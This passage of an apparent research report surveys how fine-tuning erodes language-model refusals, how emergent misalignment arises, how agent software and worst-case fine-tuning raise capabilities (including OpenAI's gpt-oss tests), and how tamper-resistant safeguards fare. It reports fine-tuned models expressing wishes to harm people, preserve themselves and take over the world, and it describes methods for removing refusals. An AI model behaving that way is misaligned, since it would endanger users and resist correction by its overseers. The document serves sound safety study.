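Guo and colleagues present their account as a replacement for the one based on conflicting gradients. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, Llama still answered 52.7 per cent of the harmful instructions, compared with 76.2 per cent after fine-tuning on a random selection. This shows that a few bad examples cannot explain the whole effect. It does not rule out conflict in general, because Guo and colleagues compared individual examples with harmful data, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared each update during training with the gradient for refusing. The two accounts may well describe one process, in which the updates conflict and the damage appears where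 the network turns recognition into words. The evidence for both comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently.

### What a single test can establish

A customer who knows about these effects can test the tuned model before using it. Fraser and colleagues set out to compare ways of preventing the damage, but found that they first had to check how reliable such tests are. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times with the same data and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They saved the model after every pass through the data and tested each saved version on 440 unsafe requests.

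Every tuned model was more harmful than the original, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly answered 73 per cent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. This is probably because refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, so small differences between runs have large effects on them, but the experiment did not test this.

Chance also affects the model's answers. Chat models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model answers about 78 per cent of 440 requests, this randomness gives the score a standard deviation of at most two percentage points. Two tests of one unaltered model can therefore easily differ by three points. A gap of nine is hard to explain this way, and most of it probably reflects real differences between the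 tuned models. Scores from repeated tests also generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Tern, the hypothetical assistant from earlier, on its customer-service records and tests the resulting model once. The test applies only to that set of weights. If the bank retrains next month with newer records, or even with the same records and a new random seed, it has a different model and needs a new test. The bank also cannot learn much about a protective method by comparing one run that uses it with one that doesn't, because a fall from 82 to 73 per cent might be due to the seed alone.

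If the bank sees no harmful answers in 440 independent trials, it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.7 per cent, and only for requests like those in the test. A safety claim that assumes a rate of one in a million would need far more evidence.

### Protecting refusals during training and repairing them afterwards

Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a defence based on the conflicting-gradients account and call it safety-preserving fine-tuning. At every step, the training program computes the gradient for the customer's data and the gradient for a single harmful request paired with a refusal. If the inner product of the two is negative, the program removes the part of the customer's update that lies along the main directions of the refusal gradient. Otherwise, it applies the update unchanged.

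Suppose a model has only two weights, the refusal gradient is (1, 0), and the customer's gradient is (−0.3, 2). Their inner product is −0.3, so the full update would make the refusal less likely. The program drops the first entry and applies (0, 2), which keeps nearly all of the customer's update and, to a first approximation, doesn't change how likely the refusal is. The approximation errors can add up over many steps, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove an upper bound on this drift that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

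On the database task, this method reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 28.5 per cent to zero. The task score was 98.0 per cent, compared with 98.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.4 before any fine-tuning. For Mistral 7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 34.5 to 4.2 per cent, and the task score from 85.6 to 85.1. Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe the extra computation as marginal. Both models ended up safer on this measure than before any fine-tuning, so they may also have begun to refuse harmless requests, which task scores and MMLU would not reveal.

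Other defences restrain each update more when the training data looks more dangerous. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) estimate the risk with either a simple detector on the model's activations or a second AI model, and hold the tuned model closer to the original when the risk is high. Even when all the training data was harmful, the method kept the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

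The alternative is to let the refusals weaken and restore them afterwards. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its task, then trained it briefly on one harmful request paired with a refusal, selected from 256 candidates. They also tested this on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required at least ten examples. Training on database queries had raised GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers from zero to 12.4 per cent, and the repair brought it back to zero. The task score fell from 100.0 to 99.8 per cent, and the repair took about 0.01 hours of GPU time.

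The repair works less well on a model that was never very safe. Mistral 7B answered 23.6 per cent of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 34.5 per cent after the database training and 17 per cent after the repair. As with the attempts to repair Gemma 2, a company has to test whether the repair worked.

A company that downloads a tuned model may not want to train it further. For such cases, Han and Takahashi made a small adapter that uses the refusal directions described earlier to strengthen refusals instead of weakening them. They extract a direction from the original chat model and add it to the weights of its descendants. This raised the Llama models' average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost, with little effect on general ability or on answers to harmless requests. The Qwen models also gained in safety, but with clearer losses in general ability, answers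 to harmless requests, or both. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the adapter withstands a deliberate attack, and anyone who has the weights can detach it.

A provider can build any of these methods into its fine-tuning service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend them.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws and then asked it about other topics. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the tuned model expressed a willingness to harm and kill people, a desire to preserve itself and a goal of taking over the world. Nothing of the kind appeared in its training data. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code as a control did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from the flaws in the code rather than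 from training on code in general.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because they had brought out interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate because the results could not influence the choice of questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They wrote 240 sentence openings for the models to complete, on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and phrased them so as not to invite a harmful reply. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each completion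 from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, which cancels out the effect of training on code in general.

GPT-4o showed the effect, with a difference of 2.38 points. Among the open-weight models, five showed it in at least one of two training runs:

| Model | Weights (billions) | First run | Second run |
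|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, base model | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 30B, base model | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two were consistent, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect becomes reliable above about 200 billion weights. The correlation with size is statistically significant (0.67 across 13 models), but the threshold is based on very few large models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

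Training on bad medical advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless advice to patients, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same test. However, the test includes questions about human safety, so it partly measures what the training taught, and the result is weaker evidence of a broad change than it seems. Truthfulness is less closely related to the training, and it declined in only seven of the 12 models.

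A careful customer could cause the same problem by accident. The insecure code and the medical advice were deliberately bad, but a company's old code can contain security flaws that nobody has noticed. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which models became misaligned after training that rewarded them for exploiting flaws in how a task was scored, even though the data contained no harmful content.

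### Personas as an explanation

OpenAI's summary *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (June 2025) offers an explanation based on the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, some of them careless or dishonest. In this explanation, training on bad answers in one field can make the model act more like such a person everywhere.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI first released in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations down into many separate features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. When the researchers artificially strengthened features in the original model, one pushed it towards misalignment more than any other. The documents that activated this feature most contained quotations from morally questionable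 characters. Jailbreaks that ask a model to play a different character also activated it, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in whatever way makes the training answers more likely. If the model already contains a feature for malicious characters, strengthening that feature makes every insecure program in the training data more likely, but it also changes the model's other answers. This would explain why training on insecure code affects answers about friendship.

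Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour. Like the repair of refusals, this suggests that the earlier training had changed which abilities the model tended to use, without erasing the ones behind its good behaviour.

Besides the toxic persona, the loss of helpful features seems to contribute to emergent misalignment, though it doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that had weakened during the harmful training. Strengthening some of these features also realigned the model, but weakening them in the original model often did little to misalign it.

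Nobody has yet established why the effects of narrow training spread so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that supporters of each explanation have tested it on their own combination of models, data and training methods, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. It also cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. A single bad persona would not obviously predict this difference.

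### Whether customers can avoid it

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, this version had already learned 93 per cent of the task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. OpenAI's service did not give them this control over GPT-4o, so they trained it in much smaller steps, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

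Stopping training early never worked as well for models fine-tuned on medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after 39 per cent of the learning, and no model could keep 90 per cent of its task performance without becoming misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism, even about changes to the training schedule. The researchers tried several changes but found no strong example of a model that learned its narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. The two papers' results may differ because they measure learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much of the skill the model had acquired, while Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared training loss, which can keep falling after the model has mastered the skill. A customer who cares only about the skill can stop training at that point.

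A model that passes the test after early stopping may still be misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to bring the misalignment back with hostile prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek V3.1 resisted them about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3 235B behaved like its fully trained, misaligned version.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several other remedies and finds that they, too, often suppress the behaviour without removing it. In one study it cites, three mitigations reduced misalignment overall, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

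*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the result depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples appeared to cure the models almost instantly, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This does not show that answer length explains OpenAI's quick repair, but a customer who relies on such a repair should rule out that explanation.

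The replications leave little doubt that the effect exists in GPT-4o and some large open-weight models. It is still hard to predict whether a particular customer's training will cause it. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Customers might one day be able to use this to choose which questions to test.

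### A model that has only lost its refusals

A copy of Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca that now answers most harmful requests is not emergently misaligned. An emergently misaligned model introduces harm into a conversation that contained none. This model tries to help when asked how to make a weapon, but it gives the same sensible answer as before when asked how to treat a friend after a betrayal. People might call it misaligned because it no longer behaves as Meta intended, but the harmful purpose comes from the user, and the model has only stopped refusing.

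*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also treats the loss of refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures. A test can distinguish them only if it doesn't ask for anything harmful. A model without refusals will write a violent speech on request, so a test that counted the speech as evidence of violent aims would wrongly find emergent misalignment in every model that had merely become obedient. Schreiber and Goldstein's neutral openings avoid this problem.

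However, they define misalignment as the difference between a model trained on bad data and one trained on good data, so a model trained on harmless data can never count as misaligned. If ordinary fine-tuning did sometimes make a model volunteer harmful advice, this measure would hide it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* addresses this by comparing each tuned model with its own starting point on eight kinds of misconduct. It also pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports refusals separately.

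The distinction changes what a safety claim has to cover. In the formula for r, losing refusals raises h only for harmful requests, which are usually a small share of the total, while emergent misalignment raises h for ordinary requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A model that answers three-quarters of the harmful requests but otherwise behaves well gives 0.75 harmful answers per thousand requests. A model that refuses every harmful request but misbehaves on 1 per cent of the others gives about ten. These answers may be less dangerous than instructions for a weapon, but they reach people who did not ask for them. A classifier that reads only the requests would let all ten through, because nothing the users wrote would look suspicious.

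## Capabilities added after release

To disprove a developer's claim that its model cannot do a task, someone has to get the model to do it, and removing the model's refusals is not enough. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical assistant, fails every ransomware task before release, and a year later someone uses it to produce working ransomware. Tern may have had the ability all along, in which case the developer's claim was wrong from the start. Or the person may have added the ability through training or tools, in which case the claim was true at release and became false later. More thorough testing can find only abilities the model already has, so the developer also has to estimate what other people could add.

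The boundary between capabilities in a model's weights and those added after release is unclear in practice. If Tern completes a task only after reading a web page, some of the skill came from its weights and some from the page.

### How a finished model improves

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model's performance after its main training. Some only change the prompt, for example by asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step. The model can then use each step as input for the next, which helps with problems that it cannot solve in one go.

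Other techniques run the model many times on the same problem and select one of its answers. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The user still needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as running the code the model wrote or training a second model to rate the attempts. Better prompting and repeated attempts mostly uncover abilities the model already had.

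Tools extend what a model can do without changing its weights. A calculator does arithmetic that the model gets wrong, and a browser finds facts that it never learned. Agent software, also called a harness or scaffold, is the program that gives a model its instructions, runs its tool calls, returns the results and controls how much of the history is included in its input. Further training changes the weights and can add knowledge and skill. Davidson and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that beat a 540-billion-parameter one on hard mathematics after fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific papers.

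### Compute-equivalent gain

These techniques improve scores on different tests, and five points on one test may mean much more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted the improvements into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of calculation spent on training a model. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the new technique. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

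CEG = C′ / C.

The definition assumes that both models were trained as efficiently as possible.

In one example, experimenters fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion weights, to solve mathematical word problems. They also trained a verifier, a version of the model that predicts whether a proposed solution is correct. For each problem, they had the smaller model generate 100 solutions and used the one the verifier rated highest as its answer. The smaller model solved more problems this way than the larger model did without a verifier.

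Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Dividing 175 by 6 gives about 29, but Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, probably because the smaller model's size is rounded down. The smaller model did better than the larger one, so the gain was greater than 26.

Training the verifier took little compute. It read 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems at about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05 per cent of 300 billion. Answering a problem took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to write 100 solutions and rate each one. That increase would be a heavy burden for a company with millions of users, but a small one for a criminal who needs a single good answer.

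Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The gains were often narrow. A model trained to use several tools, including a calculator and a translator, had a gain above 20 in mathematics and none in translation. Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced the techniques, and the tests in those papers may have been chosen because they favoured the techniques. A very high gain can also mean just that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. The figures show how much models can improve with little extra training compute, but they come from models from 2023 or earlier and cannot be applied directly to a current model.

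### Agent software and an unchanged model

Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of the benefit of agent software, because a model without agent software often cannot attempt the task. Recent studies instead run the same model in several kinds of agent software and compare the scores.

The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the test's official software. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model scored 38.3 per cent.

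OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found an even larger effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 98.6 per cent with software that used OpenAI's memory features. On the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. Astra could already learn the games, but the standard software hid much of that ability by limiting what the model could remember.

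Differences on programming tests are usually smaller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks in one test with standardised software and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and part of that spread may come from differences between the two models.

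Many of these comparisons use a single run for each combination, so chance could explain some of the gaps. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three widely used programming harnesses and repeated identical runs. On their 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13 per cent of tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out a difference between harnesses of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons, at 90 per cent confidence.

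The choice of harness made a larger difference in some cases. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, and it failed to continue that model's answers when they reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found little overall effect in tests of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. The choice of harness mainly affected cost, and explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 per cent for the choice of model.

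These results are compatible with the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. The programming harnesses were finished products that already gave the models what they needed, so replacing one with another changed little, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 software did not provide something important. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise found that the effect of agent software varies greatly between tests. A developer testing for dangerous abilities may therefore lose only a few points by choosing one good harness over another, but could miss most of an ability by using a poor one. None of these studies can measure the effect of tools that nobody has built yet.

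### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can combine all these techniques, so its developer needs to know how dangerous a modified version could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this danger for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI was preparing to release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how reliably the original model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a version modified to stop refusing.

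The researchers set out to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compare it with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers left out a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

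The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a budget of at least a million dollars for computing time. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

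Researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions with a web browser and added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it lagged furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a browser and a computer on which it could run commands. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

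The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the fine-tuned gpt-oss's results on OpenAI's biology tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
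|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding and correcting errors in procedures. In four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The conclusion that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore rests mainly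 on OpenAI's own tests.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and having it use a browser. The training mostly let the model use knowledge it already had and look up more.

Neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the tasks, and the fine-tuned one did not try to use the browser in 74 per cent of cases. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The researchers also tried other forms of training and ways of selecting among attempts, none of which added more than four points. They estimated by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when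 searching published code for weaknesses, but would risk discovery on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion was one reason OpenAI released the model.

### What the test left out

The study is strong evidence about one attacker using 2025 methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their agent software simple. Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. More training on hacking puzzles did little to correct these, but better agent software might. An attacker could also continue pretraining the model on biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which the researchers did not test.

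METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of the review. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

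METR also points out that OpenAI's study did not cover modifiers with more funding. A biology company, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then build on work that the attacker in the study could not have paid for.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models and so probably underestimated their capabilities. But even a small addition can be dangerous if the models already available are close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually cross it.

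No other open-weight developer appears to have published a comparable test of its own model since. The closest is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It calls tests of a model's worst-case capabilities after hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release. It also describes how Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but its account of that release gives no results from hostile fine-tuning.

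### The margin for "It cannot"

Let s be the highest score that testers reached with any modified version of a model, and d the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. Let e be the possible error in measuring s, and g the improvement that new methods will bring during the period the claim covers. The claim "It cannot" holds if

s + e + g < d,

so the margin, d − s, has to be larger than e + g.

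In the gpt-oss study, e alone was several points on some tests, so a margin of that size would have left nothing for later improvements. The exceptions that Liu and Han found suggest allowing 10 to 15 points for a better match between model and agent software, at least in programming. Even that would not protect a developer whose test software hid an ability as thoroughly as the standard ARC-AGI-3 software did, because no reasonable margin can cover a gap of 80 points. That developer has to fix the test before setting a margin.

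A developer can also build in the margin by setting a low pass mark for each task. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and considered the danger threshold reached if the model passed half the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense because someone who can make ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

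Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models, because more people can modify them and nobody can supervise their use. They would allow full release only if the risk would be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. They don't set an exact threshold, but treat it as a judgement that should also consider how well society could withstand the harm.

How long the safety margin lasts depends on how quickly methods improve. Suppose a model would need 20 times its training compute to become dangerous, and new techniques multiply the compute-equivalent gain by k each year. The margin then lasts ln 20 / ln k years, which is 2.7 years if k is 3 and 1.3 years if k is 10. These values of k are illustrative. Davidson and colleagues left estimating the real rate to future research, and without it a developer cannot reliably say how long its safety claim will hold. Falling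 computing costs shorten the period further, because people with smaller budgets can then afford the modifications used in the original test.

A developer can still claim, more narrowly, that nobody with a stated budget could have reached the threshold using the methods known on a stated date. The provider of a hosted model can retest whenever a significant new tool appears and restrict access if the result is worse. The developer of an open-weight model can also retest, but it has to choose its safety margin before release, and that margin has to remain large enough for as long as people use the weights.

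## Safeguards built to withstand modification

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise what people do with them, but it can try to make the model harder to misuse before release. Researchers have worked on two kinds of defence. One trains the model to resist later harmful fine-tuning. The other leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it if someone removes its refusals. Defences of the first kind have mostly failed when other people attacked them. Leaving knowledge out has held up better, at least in tests by the researchers who developed the approach, but a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt.

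### A definition that includes usefulness

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only raise the cost. A measure of tamper resistance therefore has to state what the attacker can afford. Let θ be the released weights and B the attacker's budget, which may be a number of training steps, an amount of computing time or a sum of money. An attack a turns θ into altered weights a(θ). Let H be a model's score on a test of harmfulness and U its score on a test of usefulness. The worst outcome within the budget is

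H*(B) = max H(a(θ)), over all attacks a that cost at most B and keep U(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(θ).

Here δ is the largest share of the model's usefulness that may be lost in the attack. A lower H* means a more tamper-resistant safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets δ at 10 per cent in a comparison of 21 open-weight models.

The usefulness condition excludes models that comply with every request but can do very little. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, the resulting version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU, down from 59 per cent. Ranking by harmfulness alone would have put that model above one that refused a little more often but could still help a criminal.

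The released model must also be useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. The condition in the formula doesn't catch this, because it compares the altered model with the released one, which is already useless. An evaluator also has to compare U(θ) with the same model's score before the developer added the defence.

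Many papers fix a level of harmfulness and report how many training steps an attacker needs to reach it, rather than fixing the number of steps and reporting the highest harmfulness reached, H*. Both results depend on the quality of the attacks. An evaluator can try only some of the possible attacks, so the true H* may be higher than measured, and the true number of steps may be lower.

### Training against simulated attacks

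The best-known defence of the first kind is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. They assume an attacker can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps. Someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could build a model without safeguards anyway.

The developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which need not withstand tampering. The training program then repeats a cycle. It picks an attack from a prepared set, makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become and calculates which change in the weights would have made it safer. After averaging this over several simulated attacks, it applies the change to the original model, throws the copies away and begins again. The aim is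 to find weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first loss, L_TR, is low when the model is still safe after the attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The second loss, which keeps the model useful, combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's activations on that text away from their starting values. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

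The program measures safety on the attacked copy but has to adjust the original, and tracing the effect of each original weight through every step of the attack may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues use an approximation. They write the attacked weights as θ + d, where θ is the original weights, and treat the shift d as fixed. A small change to an original weight then changes the attacked weight by the same amount, so the gradient from the copy applies directly to the original. In reality, changing the original weights would also change d.

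The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy towards high entropy, which means spreading its probability over many possible next tokens instead of favouring one. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step. When they instead trained the model to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps but stayed low at later ones, so the attacker only had to keep training. For refusals, they used the loss from DPO, the training method based on pairs of answers.

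They tested the knowledge version on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written to stand in for dangerous expertise without containing it. They reported that up to 26 attacks, many of which the training had not included, failed to remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps. The protection reduced the model's general ability. According to Hossain and colleagues, the original paper reported that the model's MMLU score fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, about as much as Llama lost in the most damaging of the harmless fine-tuning runs described earlier.

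### The TamperBench results

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because each research group had been testing its own defence in its own way. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already protected, one of them with TAR. They used nine kinds of tampering: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning and one attack on the model's activations. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings, and they kept the most harmful version whose MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10 per cent.

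They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which another AI model grades each answer to a harmful request. The grader gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. It doesn't check whether the instructions would work. A score of 0.74 is an average across answers, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and it rises when the model refuses less often or its answers become more specific or convincing.

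Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six forms of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, between 0.76 and 0.84, so a defence that stopped only one would have given little protection.

TAR did better than the other four protected versions, lowering Llama's worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. When a second AI model graded the answers by content, the TAR model's score rose only to 24 per cent, so the defence had also damaged its knowledge or reasoning. The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which grader is used. With a different StrongREJECT grader, the average score across harmful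 attacks was 0.41 for the TAR model and 0.76 for the unprotected one, a much larger difference.

Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven published defences to three models with 8 billion weights. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving usefulness. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, yet average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. Those models probably pose little danger despite their high harmfulness scores. They met the condition that an attack must preserve usefulness only because the defence had already removed most of it.

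The largest models in the main set had 8 billion weights, far fewer than leading open-weight models. Smaller searches on two larger models gave no sign that size helps. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. A second attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and the smaller Qwen to 0.89. These results cover only two larger models under one or two attacks, so they provide little information about the exact effect of size.

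### Why earlier papers reported more resistance

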